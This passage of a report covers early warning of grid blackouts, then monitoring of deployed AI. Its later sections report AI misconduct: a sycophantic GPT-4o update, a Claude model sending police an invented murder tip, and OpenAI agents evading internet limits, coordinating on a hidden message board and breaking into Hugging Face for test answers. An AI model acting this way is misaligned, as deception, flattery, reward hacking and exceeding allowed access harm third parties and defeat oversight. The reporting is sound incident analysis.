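On 10 August 1996 the grid of western North America broke into five parts, and 7.5 million customers lost power. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the grid lost its damping. A major line sagged into a tree and shut down, and protective equipment then inadvertently disconnected a second line. The damping ratio of the main north-south oscillation dropped from about 8% to less than 4% and then to 2%. Eventually the power swings on the lines between Oregon and California grew from about 25 to 1,600 megawatts in about 70 seconds.

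Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012), in *Predicting Critical Transitions From Time Series Synchrophasor Data*, asked whether statistics alone could have predicted the break-up. They took a two-minute window of data, subtracted slow trends such as the daily change in demand, and calculated the variance and autocorrelation of what remained. They also measured how consistently each of these rose, using Kendall's tau. They then fitted a formula that converts these four numbers into an estimated time to collapse, using 100 simulated collapses of a small grid with nine connection points. The formula predicted the timing of 20 other simulated collapses fairly well, especially when collapse was near.

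The frequency readings from the real blackout covered about 10 minutes and came from scanned printed charts. Autocorrelation and variance both rose, and the formula, which had been fitted only to a toy model of a grid, would have predicted the blackout three minutes before the real grid broke up.

A three-minute warning gives operators little time to act. In Spain in 2025, an oscillation lasted about four minutes even though operators had a protocol ready for it. Western US operators had no such warning in 1996, but several have since adopted procedures for adding lines when a dangerous oscillation appears.

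The signal may also have depended more than it seems on events that ordinary monitoring would show. According to the industry's disturbance report, the first line was lost about six minutes before the break-up, so a display of working lines would have changed before the statistics did. Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that sudden jumps, such as those caused by losing a line, can bias their measures, and suggest filtering them out. They also write that operators would need to calibrate any alarm on historical data. Data from the ten minutes before a blackout can't show how often the formula would raise a false alarm on an ordinary day.

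### 2003: an alarm system that failed silently

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Detecting its warning signs did not require statistical analysis. According to the final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 2:14 pm. The operators' screens showed no new alarms, as they would have on a quiet afternoon. Computer staff restarted the failed servers but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

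Between 3:05 and 3:41 pm, three of the utility's major lines touched trees and shut down. People outside the company phoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators saw nothing on their screens to confirm it. At 4:05 pm another line shut down and set off the cascade. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line shut down could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had an hour after the first line shut down to do this, but they did not know they needed to.

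The regional coordinator had its own check, a program that estimates the state of the whole network from a model. It was not working for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had corrected an error and forgotten to switch automatic operation back on. Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues cite as an advantage that their method needs no network model and could keep working when such a program fails. But if FirstEnergy had sent a statistical warning through its failed alarm software, the operators would not have seen that either.

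The simple remedy is to send a regular test signal, so that operators notice when it stops. Anyone who monitors AI systems for rare events needs one too, because a broken monitor and a working one with nothing to report can both show an empty screen for months at a time.

### 2025: the right response to the wrong danger

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the most severe European blackout in over 20 years. This time the operators had PMUs and knew about oscillations. The main events come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the findings of an investigation set up by the association of European grid operators, with additions from EPRI and from Venkatasubramanian and colleagues:

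| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:45 to 10:00 | Small oscillations, not severe enough to call for major action |
| 10:30 | First significant variations in voltage |
| 12:03 to 12:07 | Large oscillation, repeating about every 1.6 seconds |
| 12:19 to 12:21 | Large oscillation, repeating every 5 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:17 | Two more groups disconnect, with a combined 1,655 megawatts |
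| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The grid showed plenty of signs of slow recovery. EPRI estimated damping at 1% or less around 11:02, 11:23, 12:04 and 12:19. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator REE, looked back over the whole day with control-centre algorithms and found a small oscillation as early as 10:30.

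The operators responded to the large oscillations by reducing exports to France and switching 11 lines back into service in Spain. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues estimate that damping rose from near zero to about 6% after the first large oscillation and to about 4% after the second.

EPRI nevertheless calls these measures relatively ineffective, while the ENTSO-E panel calls them successful. Both have a stake in the matter, since two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and grid operators sat on the panel. EPRI calculated damping during the oscillations, when it was naturally low, and objected that the oscillations kept returning. The measures probably ended each oscillation without removing its cause, which would fit both sets of measurements.

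But they also raised the voltage. When more lines share the same power, each carries less, and a lightly loaded high-voltage line pushes voltage up. The voltage was still within the permitted range, but Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts was unusually close to the level at which generators disconnect to avoid damage. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) explains that each generator that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing it raised the voltage at nearby generators. The automatic defence against a blackout works by cutting off demand, so it did little to help when the problem was too much voltage.

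At 12:25, eight minutes before the collapse, a display of damping would have looked better than during any of the morning's oscillations. The operators had understood a real warning and responded to it, but their response brought the grid closer to a different kind of failure.

The voltage gave a less clear warning. EPRI regards the large, fast fluctuations between 10:30 and 11:15 as a sign that voltage control was not working. It also describes what was in effect a near miss on 22 April, when voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes, passing 440 kilovolts in places, and some of the grid's large users or producers disconnected. Nobody had published a full report on that event. It gave six days' warning of nearly the same problem, far more than any statistic in the literature on critical slowing down provides.

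The final voltage rise was too fast for operators to respond. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) estimates that the grid went from a secure state to collapse in about 78 seconds, less than the two-minute window that Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues used. Connecting more shunt reactors, devices that absorb the excess, would have lowered the voltage, but operators had to do this by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and they had no time to connect the rest.

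Operators also could not see how close each power plant was to disconnecting. Many plants had protection settings that departed from the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. EPRI understands that Spain's PMUs are on important transmission lines and not at generating sites. Fifty readings a second of the grid as a whole did not show the condition of individual plants. Even afterwards, the panel could not establish why some generators had disconnected, because their owners had no fault recordings, according to passages of the final report quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026). The power sector has the same observability problem as hospitals, even though its instruments are far better than any hospital has for its AI tools.

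### Collapses that give no warning

Critical slowing down occurs only when a system approaches a tipping point gradually. A large shock, or a change too fast for the system to adjust to, can carry it past the point in one step. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues give an example from a model of the 1996 grid. Disconnecting either of two lines between Oregon and California reduced damping from 4.8% to about 2%, but disconnecting a third line reduced it to −4.1%, which means that oscillations grow. The grid's fluctuations beforehand would not identify the dangerous line, but a simulation does. California's grid operator regularly simulates such losses on a model of the current network.

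Sensor location also matters. *Identifying System-Wide Early Warning Signs of Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (2016) found that some connection points in simulated grids gave no clear early signal. *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues, 2013) found that voltage variance was a consistently good warning of voltage collapse, while other measures were less dependable. However, voltage collapse normally means a fall in voltage, and the Iberian blackout was the first in Europe to come from a rise.

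Outside power grids, statistical warnings have a mixed record at best. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied honeybee colonies, which can collapse suddenly. Its colony models have a tipping point with critical slowing down, and the expected trends appeared in temperature records from real hives. But they also appeared in colonies that survived, and barely helped to distinguish those from colonies that collapsed. A fall in average temperature distinguished them slightly better. In simulations, the signals became reliable with 27 years of data, a longer record than any beekeeper has.

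Proverbio and colleagues point out that a system may have a tipping point, and the available data may contain a detectable signal, but that signal may still be useless for deciding what to do. Each of these three things has to be checked separately, and enthusiasm for the method has usually rested on the first two. The indicators failed more plainly in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026), which tested six and got AUCs of 0.431 to 0.567, about the same as a coin toss. A faulty procedure is unlikely to explain this result, because the researchers had checked theirs on artificial data with a known signal.

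Tests on financial crashes have given conflicting results. Guttal and colleagues (2016) found that variance in major US and European share indices rose before crashes but autocorrelation did not, and concluded that the crashes were probably not critical transitions. Diks, Hommes and Wang (2019) found signs of critical slowing down before the crash of October 1987 but mixed results for 1997, 2000 and 2008. Both findings could easily change, because there have been so few crashes and there are several reasonable ways to choose the window and remove the trend. There is little reason to expect any slowing before a crash like that of May 2010, which one large selling program helped to start.

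### Looking only at the systems that collapsed

Most of the evidence for these signals comes from past collapses, and choosing cases this way makes the signals look better than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) demonstrated this in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* with a simulated animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so the population was never drifting towards a tipping point, and picked out 266 runs in which it died out purely by chance. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the end in many of these runs, more so than in runs where the population survived.

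This happens because only an unusual string of losses can carry a healthy population down to the threshold. During that string, each reading is close to the last one and far from normal, which raises both statistics. The fallacy gets its name from a 1968 California court case, in which a prosecutor argued that very few innocent people would match a witness's description and wrongly concluded that a person who matched was very unlikely to be innocent.

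Boettiger and Hastings don't count these warnings as correct, even though the populations did die out, because at the moment of the warning a population in this position would still probably have recovered. Many others presumably had a similar run of losses and did recover, but nobody studies them, because nothing happened. Their 2013 paper *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* adds that any large chance deviation can mislead in this way, whether or not a collapse follows.

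Researchers can avoid the problem by analysing every case, not only the collapses. For a grid, that would mean running the detector over years of ordinary PMU data and counting the alarms.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of collapses, gives a false alarm in 5% of months without one, and the chance of a collapse is 0.5% a month, or about once in 17 years. Over 1,000 months, the expected results are:

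| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No collapse | 50 | 945 | 995 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

```
P(collapse | alarm) = (0.80 × 0.005) / (0.80 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.995)
                    ≈ 0.074
```

Only about 7% of the alarms are true. An operator would see a false alarm about every 20 months and a true one about every 21 years, so they might never see a true one in their career. The air traffic controllers' conflict alert had a smaller share of nuisance alerts, at 81% to 87%.

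A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but catches fewer collapses. If it cut false alarms to 1% a month but caught only half of the collapses, 20% of alarms would be true. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting the trade-off between missed events and false alarms before relying on any signal, to find out whether the data can support a useful one.

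The 5% is also harder to achieve than it sounds. A detector that checks the grid once a minute makes about 43,000 checks a month, so it could raise only one false alarm in roughly 860,000 checks.

An alarm that is 7% likely to be true can still be useful, because it raises the estimated chance of a collapse about fifteenfold. Whether to act on it depends on how disruptive the response would be. Calling in an extra engineer 12 times for nothing is worthwhile if the thirteenth call prevents a national blackout, but cutting off a city 12 times for nothing is not. Spain's experience suggests that even routine precautions can have downsides that nobody has calculated.

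### Machine-learning detectors

Variance and autocorrelation are crude summaries, and a neural network might extract more information from the same data. *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (Bury et al., 2021) trained a network on a large collection of simulated systems, some approaching a tipping point and some not. The network outperformed the two standard signals on most of the test cases, which included climate records and laboratory data, and could often identify the type of tipping point ahead. The type matters because a system about to start oscillating needs a different response from one about to drop to a new level.

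Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, studied collapses caused by fast change, where the standard theory predicts no slowing. Their network could estimate the chance of a collapse in three simulated systems. If this works on real data, it would remove one of the main limits of statistical warnings.

These networks learn from simulations because real collapses are too rare to train on, so their accuracy on a real system depends on how well the simulations resemble it. They can also be sensitive to small choices in data preparation. Dablander and Bury (2022) showed that the 2021 network could wrongly flag a stable series, depending on how the analyst had removed slow trends. Even a better detector can raise mostly false alarms, because collapses are rare. If the chance of collapse is 0.5% a month, a network that caught every collapse would need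 a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% a month for half of its alarms to be true.

### Is there anything to measure in deployed AI?

To use critical slowing down on an AI system, someone would need a variable that returns to a normal level after a disturbance, that has a tipping point, and that somebody measures often enough. Few of the variables that hospitals, banks and providers could record meet all three conditions:

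| Variable | Returns to normal after a disturbance? | Tipping point? | Frequency of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time of a provider's servers | Yes, as waiting requests clear | Yes, under heavy load | Many times a second |
| Share of hospital patients with a sepsis alert | Partly, as patients come and go | None known | Daily |
| Sensitivity of a hospital's prediction tool | No, it usually stays low until someone fixes it | None known | About 10 cases a month at a small hospital |
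| Similarity of errors across banks' models | Unknown | Unknown | Hardly ever |

A shortage of data alone rules out much of this. The standard error of an estimate of φ is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n), where n is the number of readings. Two minutes of grid data at 30 readings a second gives 3,600 readings, enough to estimate a φ of 0.5 to within about 0.03 (two standard errors). A year of monthly figures gives 12 readings and a margin of about 0.5, so almost any value between 0 and 1 would fit.

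More data would not solve the problem for most AI tools. A hospital model that slowly loses accuracy, for example, drifts without a tipping point. It has no level to return to, so there is no slowing recovery to detect. The CUSUM chart suits this case better because it tests for the decline directly.

Server load is the best candidate for a similar warning in AI services. When a service becomes slow, customers' software often gives up waiting and resends the request, which adds load and slows the service further. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes how large computer systems can get stuck in this state even after the original cause has gone. As a service nears its capacity, it takes longer to clear a small burst of requests, which is close to the textbook form of critical slowing down. Engineers could test this signal on months of ordinary data, including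 all the periods when nothing went wrong.

This would be worth trying, but response times can't show whether a quick answer is wrong, and usually only the provider has a full record of them.

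## Model providers: faults found late in their own systems

A provider that runs its own model can record much more than response times. Because it handles every customer's traffic, it is better placed than anyone else to notice a fault that reaches every sector. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, providers took between three days and ten weeks to confirm that something was wrong:

| | Bugs in Claude | Flattering GPT-4o | False tip to the police |
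|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 August 2025 | 24 April 2025 | 18 July 2026 |
| First sign | Users' complaints in early August | Testers' doubts before release | An email that went to the police's spam folder |
| Provider confirms the fault | By 4 September | 27 April | 28 September |
| Public disclosure | 8 September | Within the next week | 9 October |
| Days from start to confirmation | 30 | 3 | 72 |

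### Three bugs in Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, normally runs standard tests on a change and tries it on a small group of users first. In August 2025 three bugs got past these checks, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*:

| What went wrong | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August to 4 September | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour |
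| A wrong setting made very unlikely words likely | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| A shortcut for finding the most likely next word sometimes gave completely wrong results | 25 or 26 August to 4 September, or 12 September for one model | Worse answers, confirmed for one model and suspected for two others |

Engineers had unknowingly hidden the third bug with a workaround in December 2024. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug was hard to reproduce, since the same question could work once and fail the next time.

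Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. On 29 August its engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong kind of server. Complaints jumped, but the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with the change. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

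Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests were noisy and did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It did not run quality tests continuously on the servers customers used. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, which made the bugs harder to find and reproduce.

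A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is very hard to detect from the overall error rate. Suppose 10% of answers from a normal server contain a mistake, compared with 30% from a wrong one. The overall rate then rises only from 10% to 10.16%. By the formula used earlier for the sepsis tool, engineers would have to grade about 218,000 answers to detect the rise. With 16% of requests going to the wrong servers, about 590 would be enough. But if they graded answers from each type of server separately, they would need only about 20 from the wrong type, even in the first week. Anthropic had the records to make this comparison, but nobody had a reason to suspect the routing.

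Deployers heard about the problem late. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a user's blog post, quotes a public notice from 8 September, more than a month after the first bug. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident resolved on 17 September, while the routing fix was still reaching customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service. The fault was much rarer there, affecting at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so it would have been even harder for those customers to notice.

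### A flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the new score weakened another score that had limited flattery. It had also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

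Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. The automated test results were good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

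The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and the test. The testers' judgment was more independent. However, OpenAI does not report how often testers feel that a model is slightly off when nothing is wrong, and a company that stopped every release over a vague doubt might never release anything. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such doubts even when the A/B results look good, and has added tests for sycophancy.

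OpenAI reacted quickly once the update was out. It finished the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday was sure that the model's behaviour was faulty. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It probably helped a lot that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and that flattery shows up in ordinary conversation. A model that had become slightly worse at reading laboratory results could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

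OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. An organisation whose staff relied on ChatGPT would have had no update date to compare with the start of its own problems.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 a Claude model submitted an invented witness account of a real, unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One of the pages had a form for tips.

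Philadelphia police received a homicide tip without knowing that an AI had written it, and it went to their spam folder, according to Wilson (2026), in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*. Anthropic had a log of the test but did not find the tip in it until 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which relies on local television coverage. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, and published a report two days after that. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

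Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action, some on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says it has notified each agency involved and that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That is probably true of the tip, but only because a spam filter, not Anthropic's monitoring, stopped it before any detective spent time on it.

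Anthropic had already been searching its logs that summer for a more serious problem, cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the search grew:

1. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in a test) found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July.
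2. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, noticed that the scan had missed some. These contained a fourth incident, from January.
3. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The fourth incident had been in the logs for about seven months, and Anthropic found it because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider. The wider search is impressively large, but it was designed to find break-ins, so it could miss incidents such as a false tip sent through a public form. Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts is also a weakness because the reviewer may overlook the same things as the model under review, much as different companies' models make correlated errors.

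Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). (The law on reporting such events comes up with the Hugging Face breach.)

### How often people notice before the monitors do

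Providers choose which of their failures to write about, so three cases do not show how quickly they usually notice. The best figures come from Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, who used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. They compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services, such as the one through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models, with incidents in its other cloud services:

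| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not automated monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to contain an incident (in units that hide the real figures) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The monitors for AI services therefore missed more real problems and raised more false alarms. Many were adapted from monitors for other kinds of software. Chen and colleagues describe one that raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It can detect that a server is down, but it misses fluent wrong answers because they count as successful calls.

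The researchers also studied a smaller set of severe incidents in detail. In 14.5% of them, the service returned an answer without raising an error, but the answer was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. Users often had to report these incidents themselves. The Claude bugs were of the same type.

Monitors probably miss more than 38.3% of all faults, because the records contain only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. However, 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and monitoring may have improved since early 2024. The researchers did the work at Microsoft and warn that other providers may differ.

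### Summarising conversations without reading them

Providers can learn something from their logs without having staff read individual conversations. Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups descriptions with similar numbers.
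3. A language model gives each group a title and a summary.
4. Software removes groups with too few conversations or users, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private details.

Analysts then see the groups and their sizes, for example that some share of conversations concerned debugging code. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used*, brings together figures on use by occupation from several providers' data. Some are approximate, and they cover different periods:

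| Type of work | Claude.ai | ChatGPT | Claude through other companies' software | World workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 36.0% | 36.6% | 51.7% | 1.8% |
| Education | 16.2% | 8.9% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Arts, design and entertainment | 10.6% | 9.9% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Office and administration | 8.3% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 4.8% |
| Science | 5.8% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| All other work | 23.0% | 31.7% | 18.1% | 89.4% |

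These figures give a rough measure of exposure, which incident databases lack. If office work doubled its share, for example, a provider would know to test its models more on office tasks. But the figures sort use by occupation rather than sector, so a programmer at a hospital and one at a bank both count under computing, while doctors, nurses and bankers all fall under "all other work". The shares also depend on how use is sorted. Computing made up only 6.5% of use in a study of Microsoft's Copilot, partly because that study spread general activities such as writing across many occupations.

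Removing small groups of conversations protects privacy but can hide the start of a problem. Suppose the system removes any group with fewer than 1,000 conversations, and a model starts giving the wrong dose for a particular drug, in 600 conversations across 15 hospitals. Analysts would see those conversations only as part of a larger group about medicines, if at all. The summary of that group would describe what people asked about, so it would not show that the answers were wrong.

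A provider could also use the same logs to measure how often users complained that an answer was wrong, and compare that rate between model versions or types of server. This might have exposed the routing bug in Claude much sooner, without engineers having to read private conversations. But it would still depend on users recognising a bad answer.

### What a provider cannot see

Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their questions and answers. The provider may still screen this traffic as it passes through, but it cannot search it later, and Anthropic found the false tip by searching stored logs. Hospitals and banks have especially good reasons to want these contracts because they handle confidential records, so the gaps in a provider's logs are probably largest in the sectors where a fault could do the most damage.

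Even complete logs contain only part of the evidence. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an incident can be split among cloud companies, the developers who build products on a model and the organisations that use those products. Suppose a model starts to leave one medicine out of the hospital discharge summaries it writes. The provider has thousands of well-written summaries, and the software company knows which version of its product requested them. Only the hospital can check the summaries against the prescriptions and see which patients returned.

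Open-weight models are even harder to monitor. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone can run the model on their own computers. No provider then sees the traffic, and the developer may not know who is using the model. The developer also can't withdraw a faulty version the way OpenAI withdrew one of GPT-4o. It can publish a corrected version, but each deployer has to hear about it and install it.

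In some ways open-weight models are easier to monitor. The model does not change unless the deployer changes it, so a hospital that tested one in January can know it is running the same model in June. Outside researchers can also download the exact model a hospital uses and test it as much as they like, but they cannot find out how many hospitals use it or what happens to the patients.

### Counting agents' tools from outside

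Outsiders can measure some kinds of use without providers' logs. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the University of Oxford, did this for AI agents by studying the tools developers publish for them. An agent needs a tool for each kind of action it takes outside the conversation, such as searching a database, sending an email or making a payment. Many tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, and developers share them in packages called MCP servers.

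Stein searched two public sites, GitHub and Smithery, and found 19,388 MCP servers containing 177,436 tools, which developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into those that only read information, those that help an agent reason, and those that change something, which Stein calls action tools. Fourteen people each checked 100 of the results and agreed with the model 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein counted monthly downloads, which were available for 3,854 servers.

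Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Most tools were for software development, and Stein found few for high-stakes work outside finance. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions. The number of servers with tools for making payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein tracked these servers as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities.

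The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, but the number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so payments probably did not become a larger part of what agents could do. The absolute number may matter more to a financial regulator, since each new server gives agents another way to move money.

Tracking public tools can show what agents will soon be doing. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into Claude.ai and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. Tracking also covers open-weight models, because developers can download the same tools whichever model their agents use.

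Downloads, like GitHub stars, are only a rough guide to use. A bank may run a private tool a million times a day without appearing in the count. Stein had to assume that each download of a server meant one use of every tool on it. The data also do not show which organisation or model is behind a download. General-purpose tools are the hardest to interpret, because an agent can use the same browser tool to book a train or fill in a police form. The share of downloads that were general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50%. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start to write their own tools as needed.

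## The Hugging Face breach of 2026: what reporting laws caught

A provider's agents can also do damage during pre-release testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The EU and California already required developers to report some AI incidents, and New York and Illinois had similar laws on the way. The breach is a good test of which events such laws bring to a government's attention.

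### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI (2026), it ran the test without the filters that stop its released models from doing high-risk hacking, and it gave the agents no direct internet access. The agents reached the internet anyway and went to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. An internal research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

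| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage, fixes the immediate problem and later resumes the tests |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and stops it |
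| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, having also told law enforcement |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Hugging Face found the intrusion within days but could see only the activity on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model was behind the agents. OpenAI had records that would have identified the model, but it did not send its alert until eight days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems and three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

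The first sign came about seven weeks before the alert. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. They therefore treated the outage as an ordinary security problem.

Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. It tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The agents had obtained some private data, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

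### The EU's two duties

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes, as set out by the law firm DLA Piper (2025):

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

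DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticised. "Irreversible" is especially awkward for a power grid. A national blackout that ends within a day is plainly serious, but a lawyer could argue that it was reversible.

Two separate duties rely on the idea of a serious incident:

| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | The most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) |
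|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider | Provider |
| Who receives the report | National authorities | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | "Without undue delay" |
| Start | Originally August 2026, now probably December 2027 in practice | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

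The law firm Hunton's notice, *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, gives August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but the EU has since postponed its main rules for high-risk systems. One of these, which requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights, now applies from 2 December 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before the rules that define them apply.

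The delay matters for field-level monitoring because this is the duty that covers AI in areas such as credit and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. But nobody has to report until the first serious harm has happened, so the warning would come in time only for later victims.

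For general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes a duty to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Was the breach reportable in the EU?

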